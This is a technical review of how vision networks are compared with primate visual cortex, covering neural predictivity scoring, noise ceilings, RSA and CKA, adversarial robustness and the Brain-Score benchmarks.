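# Neural predictivity and brain-aligned vision models: how artificial networks are compared with visual cortex, and whether fitting them to brain data makes them safer

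## Visual cortex, artificial vision networks and the ways they fail

Neural predictivity measures how closely the internal activity of an artificial vision network tracks the activity of neurons in visual cortex. To compute it, a researcher shows the same images to a network and to a monkey, mouse or person, fits a mapping from the network's activity to the neural responses on some of the images, and tests how accurately that mapping predicts the responses to the rest. Neuroscientists use the measure to test models of vision. It is central to Brain-Score, a public benchmarking platform for models of the primate visual system, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) set out in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*. Some researchers also train networks on the neural recordings, hoping that a network closer to the brain will share some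 of the brain's reliability. Image classifiers make errors that no person would make, and an attacker can produce some of those errors at will. The safety question is whether training on brain data can reduce these errors.

### The ventral stream

The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1 (primary visual cortex), then to V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). According to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012), each cortical area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and image-selective activity has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. Object recognition is hard because the same car casts a different pattern on the retina every time its position, distance,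 angle, lighting or background changes. The brain has to treat all those patterns as the same object while still telling it apart from other objects.

V1 neurons respond to edges. In the classic account, a "simple cell" combines its inputs roughly like a logical AND. It fires when light falls along a line of neighbouring points, so it responds best to a bar at one orientation in one place. A "complex cell" pools simple cells of the same orientation roughly like an OR, so it still responds if the bar shifts a little.

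V2 is harder to characterise. Its best-known property is a preference for natural textures. According to *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, most V2 cells respond more strongly to these textures than to noise images that have the same mix of coarse and fine detail but lack a real texture's higher-order regularities. In V1 the difference appears only late in the response, possibly because of feedback from V2.

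V4 neurons respond to larger areas of the visual field. *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T* lists preferences for colour, texture, orientation, curvature and motion, among other features. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) found patches of V4 less than a millimetre across in which neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones.

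IT neurons respond to still more complex combinations of features. Most of them fire for more than one face or object, contrary to the popular picture. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, with no obvious common feature. IT neurons are also tolerant, meaning that a neuron that responds more strongly to chairs than to boats still does so when the objects move or change size, even though its firing rate changes.

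DiCarlo and colleagues describe the chain geometrically. The firing rates of *n* neurons are a point in *n*-dimensional space. All the views of one car form a surface in that space, and all the views of one face form another. Early in the chain the two surfaces are crumpled together like sheets of paper in a ball, and no flat boundary separates them. By IT they have flattened out enough that a weighted sum of firing rates, followed by a threshold, can tell car from face, and a few hundred neurons are enough to do this well. The chain puts information about identity into a form that a very simple readout can use, without adding any information about the image. As a working hypothesis, they treat the first 200 milliseconds or so as a largely one-way cascade. Cortical areas also send signals backwards, and processing cluttered scenes probably requires them.

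### What the recordings measure

Electrodes detect the voltage changes that neurons produce when they fire. They sample 20,000 or more times a second, fast enough to time each spike to under a millisecond. Software can sort the spikes by waveform and assign them to individual neurons, with some errors, or the experimenter can skip the sorting and count all the spikes near an electrode ("multi-unit activity"). *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* describes a large recent set of such recordings, the THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset. It comes from 15 electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT of two macaques, which viewed more than 20,000 images once each and another 100 images 30 times each. The repeats matter because a neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations.

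Calcium imaging is less direct. Neurons carry a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium enters the cell during firing, and a microscope films them, usually at 1 to 30 frames a second and to a depth of less than a millimetre. But experimenters can follow tens of thousands of neurons at once and find the same ones again days later. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared imaging with electrode recording in mice under closely matched conditions, using 41,578 imaged neurons and 11,030 recorded with electrodes. The methods agreed about which stimuli neurons preferred. But a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons appeared more selective in imaging, partly because the indicator exaggerates bursts of spikes and misses isolated ones.

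Functional MRI (fMRI), the usual source of human data, measures blood oxygenation, which changes a few seconds after neural activity, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of the method, reports that the signal reflects metabolic demand and follows the summed electrical activity around synapses more closely than it follows spikes. The Natural Scenes Dataset, used in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, holds responses from eight people to 9,000–10,000 images each, in volume elements (voxels) 1.8 millimetres wide. Each voxel averages over a very large number of neurons, so voxel responses are a much coarser target for a network to predict than spikes.

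Mice supply a lot of the calcium imaging data, but they have poor visual acuity and devote little cortex to vision, so they are a doubtful guide to hierarchical object recognition, as Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025) point out in *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*.

### Layers, units and training

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Layers of units connect the input to the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinearity, typically one that sets negative values to zero. In a convolutional network, units apply the same small filter at every position in the image, and pooling layers then summarise each neighbourhood, for example by keeping only the largest response. These operations resemble simple and complex cells because the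 visual system inspired the design. The last layers combine the results into category scores. A layer's activations are the values of all its units for a given image, and these are the "internal activity" that researchers compare with neurons.

The weights start random. Training runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores get further from the correct label), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard training set, ImageNet, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. This training uses no neural recordings.

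Even so, the layers of a trained network correspond roughly to stages of the ventral stream. Lanfranchi and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that, in primates, early layers best explain activity in early visual areas and later layers best explain activity in IT. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1 for most training tasks, but that the same layer best predicted both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained on tasks such as edge detection or jigsaw puzzles.

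Untrained networks are a useful control in general, because a network can match the brain on some property for a reason that has nothing to do with vision. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether VGG-16, a standard network, shares a known property of high-level visual neurons, whose response to two objects together is about the average of their responses to each alone. The trained network came fairly close. The untrained network matched the rule perfectly, but only because it responded to every image in nearly the same way (the correlation between responses to any two images was about 0.98), so the average of two responses was nearly the same as either one.

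### The founding result

The case for taking the resemblance seriously goes back to *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The team recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 of two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories on unrelated backgrounds, with wide variation in position, size and pose. The team then ran thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. They measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object category from each network's output units, and how well a weighted sum of those units predicted each IT site's responses to images not used to fit the weights.

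The networks had one to three layers and random filter weights. They differed in 57 parameters, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. The researchers drew 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for good object recognition, and found 1,876 by searching directly for a good fit to IT. In all three groups, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 in the random group and 0.78 in the group selected for recognition, although that search had used no neural data. The networks best at recognition predicted IT as well as those selected for neural fit, which were worse at recognition.

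Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network and optimised it for recognition on a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. They used neural data only to fit the final weighted sum. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variance left after allowing for trial-to-trial noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its second-to-last layer predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4.

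The network captured something about the neural responses beyond category labels. IT neurons are sensitive to category, so the researchers tested how well category information alone could predict responses, using a hypothetical model given the correct category of every image. This model predicted IT responses above chance but well below the network, and it explained essentially nothing in V4.

This is good evidence that selecting networks in this family for recognition also selects for similarity to IT and V4. The networks still leave about half of the explainable variance at single sites unaccounted for. The result isn't evidence for or against robustness, because the test images included none altered to fool a network.

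### Adversarial examples and other failures

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual bounded form of the attack, which amounts to this:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y), \qquad x_{adv} = x + \delta^{*}$$

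Here *x* is the original image, *y* its label, *L* the model's loss and δ the change to the pixels. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most while keeping its size within ε, the perturbation budget. Most studies measure size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, so budgets under the two norms are not directly comparable. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the budget and the attack.

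Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the loss, moves the result back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Any such attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

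The bound can be far from the true value. For example, if a model rounds its inputs internally, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, although damaging changes still exist. This problem, called gradient masking, has made many defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack, the standard response, runs four attacks: two automated versions of PGD with different losses, one (FAB) that searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, and one (Square Attack) that tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. A model that merely hides its gradients tends to fail against Square Attack.

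The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the inner step finds damaging changes and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to classify the changed images correctly. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every update to the weights requires running an attack first. Hoak and colleagues note that the resulting models may still be vulnerable to new kinds of attack. The method remains the standard of comparison for any robustness gained from brain data.

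Vision networks can also fail without an attacker. Common corruptions are kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody has tailored to the model. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the broader term for accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training set, such as drawings or familiar objects in strange places. Jacob and colleagues report that VGG-16's accuracy fell by 27% when an object appeared in an incongruous scene (a hatchet in a supermarket instead of a forest). In two earlier experiments, people's accuracy fell by 13% and 14%. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the network seems to rely more on the background than people do.

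### Three claims about safety

The idea that brain-like vision models are safer contains three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The first claim is that a high neural predictivity score identifies the safer models among networks that already exist. Here "safer" means more robust, with higher accuracy either under attack at a stated budget or under common corruptions. To test the claim, researchers can score many models, attack them all and check whether predictivity correlates with robustness, as Hoak and colleagues did with 118 models.

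Testing whether training on brain data makes a model safer requires comparing versions of the same network trained with and without neural recordings. "Safer" here covers both robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar images. The test also needs a shuffled control, in which the researcher pairs the recordings with the wrong images, because an extra training signal might change a network's robustness even if its content were meaningless.

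Neural predictivity scores could identify robust models even if training on brain recordings doesn't make networks more robust, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that networks whose activity changes smoothly with the image tend both to predict neurons well and to resist attack. High scores would then identify robust models, but training on recordings would help only if it happened to make networks smoother. Alternatively, training on recordings might help, but differences in architecture and training data might hide the effect when existing models are ranked. Researchers do not always distinguish the two claims. Hoak and colleagues motivate their survey with two interventions, one that built a simulated V1 into a network and one that used neural recordings during training.

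The final claim is that brain-like models make errors people can foresee. "Safer" here means predictable, in that someone supervising the model could guess which images it will find difficult because people find the same images difficult. The relevant measure is behavioural alignment, the agreement between a model's choices or errors and those of people on the same images. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because two models that each classify 80% of a test set correctly may fail on entirely different images. One might fail on foggy photographs that people also misread, and the other on clear photographs that no person would get wrong.

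## How a neural predictivity score is computed

The usual way of computing neural predictivity dates from *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which compared dozens of image classifiers with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Later studies have changed nearly every step. Some of those changes affect which network scores highest, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed.

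### Recordings and activations

Schrimpf and colleagues used recordings from two macaques, each with one electrode array in V4 and two in IT. The monkeys passively viewed 2,560 grey-scale images, each showing one of 64 objects against a natural background. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length, and was repeated about 50 times, mixed in with the others. For each recording site (the neuron or small cluster of neurons near one electrode), the researchers took the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, relative to the response to a blank grey image, and averaged it over the repeats. This gave one number per image per site, for 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

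The window covers the period in which the responses carry most of their information about object category. Djambazovska (2023), in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, instead used 100 to 170 milliseconds, because the IT responses in those recordings were most consistent across repeats during that period. Averaging over either window discards the time course of the response within it.

The network then receives the same images, and the researcher stores the activations of one layer. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces about 3.2 million values per image, so Schrimpf and colleagues compressed each layer to 1,000 values with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. They computed those directions from 1,000 separate ImageNet photographs, so the compression stayed the same however they later divided the 2,560 test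 images.

The score also depends on which layer of the network is compared with each brain area. In 2018 the team picked layers at several depths by hand, tested each one on both V4 and IT, and reported the best layer for each area. This slightly inflates a network's score, because with enough layers, one will do well partly by luck. On the current platform, the person who submits a model specifies which layer represents each brain area, according to the documentation for BERG, a toolkit that uses Brain-Score models to simulate neural responses. In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues defended such commitments by arguing that a hypothesis about the brain has to be falsifiable. A model is harder to prove wrong if any of its layers can be matched with any area.

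### Fitting the mapping

No unit in the network corresponds to any particular neuron. The layer and the electrode array differ in size, the array picks up a tiny and more or less arbitrary sample of the cells in the area, and an array in another monkey would pick up different ones. So the researcher looks for a weighted sum of units that behaves like the neuron:

$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* lists one site's responses to the *n* training images, *X* has a row for each image and a column for each unit (or each compressed value), *w* holds the weights, and ε is the part of *y* that the weighted sum doesn't account for. The mapping is linear because a more flexible one, such as a second deep network, could learn to recognise objects itself and would then predict IT fairly well even from raw pixels. A weighted sum can only use information that the layer already holds in a simple form.

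Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training images. When units outnumber images, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict responses to new images badly. The two usual remedies are partial least squares and ridge regression.

Partial least squares (PLS) replaces the many columns of *X* with a few combinations of them, chosen because they vary together with the neuron's response. After subtracting the mean from every column of *X* and from *y*, and setting *X*₁ = *X*, the procedure repeats these steps for *k* = 1, 2, … up to *K*:

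$$w_k = \frac{X_k^\top y}{\|X_k^\top y\|}, \qquad t_k = X_k w_k, \qquad X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{t_k t_k^\top}{t_k^\top t_k} X_k$$

The weights *w*ₖ give most influence to the units that covary most with the neuron, and *t*ₖ is the resulting weighted sum for each image. The last step removes from *X* everything that *t*ₖ already accounts for, so the next round finds something new. The prediction adds up the pieces:

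$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{t_k^\top y}{t_k^\top t_k}\, t_k$$

Schrimpf and colleagues used *K* = 25. PCA, by contrast, would choose its directions without looking at the neuron at all, and might spend them on features of the images that the neuron ignores. The same idea extends to many neurons at once. In the variant that Bonner Lab (2024) describes in a tutorial, the responses form a matrix *Y* and the shared directions come from a singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two systems:

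$$X^\top Y/(n-1) = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The first columns of *U* and *V* give, respectively, the combination of units and the combination of neurons that covary most strongly. Later columns give the next strongest pairs.

Ridge regression keeps all the columns but penalises large weights:

$$w = \arg\min_w \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The penalty λ multiplies the contribution of each principal direction of *X* by *d*²/(*d*² + λ), where *d* is the corresponding singular value, which measures how much the activations vary along that direction. This barely changes the contributions of directions with a lot of variation, but shrinks towards zero those of directions with little variation, where noise can easily mislead the fit. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that predicts best within the training data. Ridge is the default in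 the framework that *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) presents to students at Stanford. A pull request to Brain-Score also uses it for a set of human fMRI benchmarks.

With the weights fixed, the researcher predicts the site's responses to the held-out images and computes the Pearson correlation between prediction and measurement:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \, \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

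Correlation does not depend on scale or offset, so a prediction that matches the neuron's response pattern at half the amplitude still scores 1. Schrimpf and colleagues took the median *r* over all the sites in an area, because the values are usually not normally distributed, and then averaged those medians over several splits of the images into training and test sets. The held-out images in this dataset show the same 64 objects as the training images, in new positions and poses and against new backgrounds. Schrimpf and colleagues say that new kinds of image would be a stricter test of generalisation.

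### Correcting for noise

Averaging a neuron's responses over 50 presentations reduces the trial-to-trial variation but doesn't remove it, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach.

To estimate it, the researcher divides the repeats of every image into two halves at random, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Suppose the correlation for some neuron is 0.6. Each half contains only half the repeats, so it is noisier than the full average, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

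$$\rho = \frac{2 r_{half}}{1 + r_{half}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.6} = 0.75$$

The formula gives the share of the variance in the full average that is real signal. Suppose the true responses have variance *S* across images, and the noise left in the full average has variance *N*. Averages over half as many repeats have noise variance 2*N*, so the two halves correlate at *S*/(*S* + 2*N*). Putting this correlation into the formula gives ρ = *S*/(*S* + *N*).

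A perfect model would predict the true responses with no noise of its own. Its correlation with the measured averages would be

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S(S+N)}} = \sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$$

The correction uses a square root because only the neural responses in the comparison are noisy. If a network predicts this neuron with a raw correlation of 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.55/0.87, or about 0.64. Squaring that gives 0.40, so the network accounts for about 40% of the explainable variance.

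Brain-Score instead divides the raw correlation by the ceiling and squares the result, judging by the sample output in its installation guide. That output gives a raw correlation of 0.2255 on IT, a ceiling of 0.8158 and a final score of 0.0764, which equals (0.2255/0.8158)². An older version of the guide lists 0.4278, 0.7488 and 0.3264, which fit the same formula. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation states only that a model matching the data at ceiling level should score 1. The ceiling seems to be ρ itself and not its square root, since the 2018 paper defines its ceilings as Spearman-Brown-corrected correlations and gives 0.817 for IT. On this convention, the example neuron scores (0.55/0.75)², or 0.54.

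Djambazovska gives another formula, which divides the squared correlation by the square root of the reliability. It also corrects for noise in the model, but this correction drops out for a network that always gives the same output for the same image. The four versions compare as follows.

| Correction | Formula | Example neuron (*r* = 0.55, ρ = 0.75) | Perfect model (*r* = √ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
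| Corrected correlation | *r*/√ρ | 0.64 | 1 |
| Explainable variance | *r*²/ρ | 0.40 | 1 |
| Brain-Score | (*r*/ρ)² | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| Djambazovska | *r*²/√ρ | 0.35 | 0.87 |

Only the first two give a perfect model a score of exactly 1. Brain-Score's version overstates the share of explainable variance that a model explains by a factor of 1/ρ, so it inflates scores most where the data are noisiest. This doesn't change how models rank on a single benchmark, because they all share the same ceiling, but it matters when someone reads a score as a percentage explained or averages scores from benchmarks with different ceilings. The best IT score in the 2018 paper, a raw 0.606 for the network DenseNet-169, becomes roughly 55% under Brain-Score's convention and 45% under the standard one.

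Work on the noise correction includes *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021), which covers how to estimate that fraction from noisy responses. Researchers also often drop the noisiest neurons before scoring, but they have no agreed cut-off. Djambazovska, for example, kept IT sites with a reliability above 0.6.

Split-half reliability compares a neuron with itself, so to reach the ceiling a model must also predict stable responses that are peculiar to one monkey. Schrimpf and colleagues call their ceilings upper bounds for this reason. They say that a ceiling based on what monkeys have in common might be fairer, but that two animals are too few to estimate it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a standard based on comparing brains, in which a model passes if it differs from a brain by no more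 than one brain differs from another. BBScore supports a version of this comparison by fitting the mapping from one monkey's V1, V4 or IT to the other's, using the THINGS recordings, which also come from only two monkeys.

### How much the fitting method matters

The same network can get different scores on the same neurons when laboratories use different methods to compute them. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, a 2021 study of mouse visual cortex, also tested its method on Brain-Score's macaque recordings. The researchers replaced PCA with sparse random projections, which compress a layer by taking random weighted sums of its units, and PLS with ridge regression. The score of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, rose from 0.550 to 0.641 on V4 and from 0.508 to 0.593 on IT. The scores of six other networks rose by an average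 of 13% on V4 and 23% on IT.

Much of that gain probably comes from differences in how the scores were calculated. The lower numbers came from Brain-Score's public leaderboard, which uses unpublished data for an extra validation step and may also have corrected and squared its scores, whereas the new figures are plain correlations. Schrimpf and colleagues had already reported almost the same correlations for AlexNet in 2018, 0.631 and 0.589, using PCA and PLS. A better comparison uses the 2018 correlations for the five networks that both groups ran in the same software library, PyTorch.

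| Network | V4, PCA and PLS (2018) | V4, random projection and ridge (2021) | IT, PCA and PLS (2018) | IT, random projection and ridge (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.589 | 0.594 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.583 | 0.623 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.629 | 0.656 | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.553 | 0.606 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 0.641 | 0.665 | 0.542 | 0.616 |

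The fitting method hardly affects V4 scores, which differ by at most 0.027. On IT, SqueezeNet 1.0's score changes by 0.074, more than the gap between the best and worst networks in the 2018 paper (0.606 and 0.542). The ranking of the five networks also changes, with AlexNet going from first to last. The two groups may have tested different layers too, so the fitting method may not explain the whole change, but a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on IT is clearly not reliable evidence that one network predicts IT better than another.

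The compression step seems to matter more than the choice between PLS and ridge. In speed tests on the mouse data, ridge and PLS differed by only 0.004 in average variance explained, and ridge was more than four times as fast. Compressing the network's activity with PCA lowered the score noticeably, probably because PCA keeps the patterns that vary most, while a neuron may depend on patterns that vary less. PCA was also the most computationally demanding step, needing more than 450 gigabytes of memory for one layer of a large network.

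A different set of images or neurons would also give slightly different scores. *Comparing Artificial And Biological Networks*, a Neuromatch Academy tutorial by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, teaches statistical tests that account for this sampling error when comparing two models.

### Comparing geometry: RSA and CKA

Predicting neural responses is one of two common ways to compare models with brains. As Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the other compares "representational geometry", the pattern of distances between images in each system. This second approach needs no fitted mapping.

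Representational similarity analysis (RSA) begins with a dissimilarity for every pair of images. If *x*ᵢ is the list of a layer's activations for image *i*, and *y*ᵢ the list of neural responses to it, a common choice is

$$D^{model}_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j), \qquad D^{brain}_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(y_i, y_j)$$

The RSA score is the correlation, usually a rank correlation, between the two sets of dissimilarities over all image pairs with *i* < *j*. With 2,560 images there are about 3.3 million pairs. A high score means that images that produce similar activations in the network's layer also tend to evoke similar patterns across the neurons.

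Centered kernel alignment (CKA) reaches a single number more directly. In its linear form, with the mean subtracted from every column of *X* and *Y*,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two image-by-image similarity matrices, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, if one treats each as a long list of numbers.

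Rotating the space of activations turns every unit into a mixture of the old ones but preserves the distances between images. This doesn't change CKA, or RSA computed with Euclidean distance. It can change RSA computed with correlation, which first subtracts each image's average over units, because a rotation can alter that average. Doubling every activation changes neither CKA nor RSA. Both measures depend only on the pattern across the whole population, so a population could match the network well overall and still contain neurons that nothing in the network resembles.

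Regression is more lenient towards the network because it can stretch or shrink each direction of the activity separately, but stricter about the brain because it has to account for every neuron. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Four images vary only in whether the object is an animal or a vehicle (*a* = +1 or −1) and whether it is large or small (*b* = +1 or −1). A network has two units with activations 10*a* and *b*, and a brain area has two neurons with responses *a* and 10*b*.

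Regression predicts both neurons perfectly, with correlations of 1, by dividing the first unit by 10 and multiplying the second by 10. But the network's responses differ greatly between animals and vehicles and only slightly with size, while the brain area shows the opposite pattern. CKA is 0.02. RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives −0.48 when the distances themselves are correlated and 0.5 when their ranks are. The rank correlation is positive because pairs that differ in both category and size are the farthest apart in both systems. Regression is the better guide to whether the information is available to a simple readout, while the geometric measures are more informative about how much of the activity is devoted to it.

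The mouse study compared networks trained on different visual tasks, and the task that best explained visual cortex depended on the measure. Ridge regression gave higher scores to networks trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as detecting texture edges and filling in missing parts of an image. On the same neurons, RSA gave higher scores to networks trained on semantic tasks, such as classifying objects and scenes.

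Some methods fall between the two. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) applies RSA to human brain data, both with the network's original features and with features reweighted to fit the data. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. BBScore also offers one-to-one matching, which pairs each neuron with a single unit instead of a mixture of units.

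Regression also doesn't lower a network's score for activity that has no counterpart in the brain, because the fit gives that activity zero weight. In March 2026 the maintainers of Brain-Score merged a benchmark that addresses this, S4b1n3 (2026), *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark*. It uses the same macaque recordings but runs the mapping backwards, measuring how well the neurons predict the network's units. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone doesn't indicate which dimensions of the brain's responses a model has recovered, so a forward score can also hide dimensions the model misses. None of these scores shows whether a good fit implies a shared mechanism.

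### Image size and background

Even when a monkey and a network are shown the same image, the monkey sees it at a certain size, while the network receives a grid of pixels with no size attached. The size the monkey sees is measured as the visual angle the image spans at the eye (an image 8 centimetres wide spans about 8 degrees from 57 centimetres away). In the 2018 recordings, the images spanned about 8 degrees. Djambazovska's survey of a decade of studies found angles from about 1 to 120 degrees in animals and from 2.9 to 20 degrees in people, while the networks nearly always received the whole image.

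To test whether this matters, Djambazovska used recordings from 88 IT sites in one macaque. The macaque viewed 75 images, each 20 degrees wide and shown 59 times, with noise replacing the original backgrounds. Nine ImageNet-trained networks received either the full image or a central crop, at least 2 degrees wide, enlarged to the standard input size. Djambazovska compared every version with the same neural responses. All nine networks predicted these responses best from crops of about 7 to 11 degrees. With the original backgrounds, the best size averaged about 12 degrees.

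These IT sites probably responded mainly to the middle 10 degrees or so of the image, so the outer parts gave the networks information that the neurons weren't using. Central crops predicted most sites better than crops from other positions, which fits this explanation. One monkey and 75 images are not enough to establish an ideal crop size, and Djambazovska doesn't propose one. But a mismatch in framing can evidently lower a network's score for reasons unrelated to how it processes images. Brain-Score handles this by requiring a statement of how many degrees each model's input covers. The benchmark then rescales the images to match, as Brain-Score's *Benchmark Tutorial* explains, so the score still depends on whether the stated value is sensible.

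Backgrounds also affect the score. In a second experiment, Djambazovska made ten versions of each of 60 photographs of objects, including the original, the object alone, and the object in an incongruous scene. One macaque viewed all 600 images 31 times each, and 46 IT sites responded reliably enough to use. Of these three versions, every network predicted responses to the isolated object best, the original next, and the incongruous scene worst. Fitting the mapping with more images didn't remove these differences. The ordering was the same with RSA and CKA, so it doesn't seem to be specific to regression.

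Djambazovska suspects that the brain handles backgrounds partly through feedback from later areas, which these one-way networks lack. The timing of the responses supports this only weakly. The networks predicted early responses (80 to 140 milliseconds) better than late ones (140 to 200 milliseconds), as expected if feedback arrives late, but responses to isolated objects were easier to predict in both periods. Whatever the cause, a study that uses cut-out objects will tend to report higher predictivity than one that uses full scenes, even for the same network and neurons. The images behind Brain-Score's original V4 and IT benchmarks show objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, so they are closest to the incongruous condition, which was the hardest of the three for the networks to predict.

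## The Brain-Score benchmarks and how models rank on them

Brain-Score combines neural predictivity for several brain areas with comparisons of behaviour, and ranks vision models by the average. The rationale is that a network can fit one brain area well and another badly, so a good model of vision has to account for many experiments at once. Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, and he and colleagues now develop it there and at EPFL, a Swiss university.

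### What the suite contains

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) gives the sizes of the datasets used in the core neural benchmarks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes two more benchmarks, one based on people's choices and one on the timing of IT responses.

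| Benchmark | Source of the data | Images | What the model has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 102 macaque neurons | 315 textures | Firing rates |
| V2 | 103 macaque neurons | The same 315 textures | Firing rates |
| V4 | 88 macaque recording sites | 2,560 objects on unrelated backgrounds | Firing rates |
| IT | 168 macaque recording sites | The same 2,560 images | Firing rates |
| Behaviour | 1,472 people | 240 objects on unrelated backgrounds | Which images are hard |
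| Object solution times | 424 macaque IT sites | 1,318 grey-scale images | When IT activity identifies the object |

None of the four firing-rate benchmarks uses ordinary photographs, although most of the networks they rank learned from photographs.

In the behavioural experiment, people saw an object for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had been. To test a network the same way, the researcher trains a simple classifier on the network's last internal layer, using 2,160 other images of the same 24 kinds of object. If the picture shows a dog and the alternative is a bear, the network's "choice" is the probability of dog divided by the combined probability of dog and bear. The benchmark converts the choices of people and network into *d*′, a measure of discrimination that corrects for a habit of favouring one answer. It then subtracts the average for each pair of objects,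 which removes the general difficulty of telling dogs from bears and leaves the difficulty of each picture. The score is the correlation between the resulting values for the network and for people, so a network that got every picture right would not get a perfect score.

Object solution time is the moment when a simple classifier reading IT activity becomes as accurate on an image as the monkey. Some images take longer than others, and the score is the correlation between the monkey's times and the model's. A network that processes each image in a single pass has no time course, so it scores zero.

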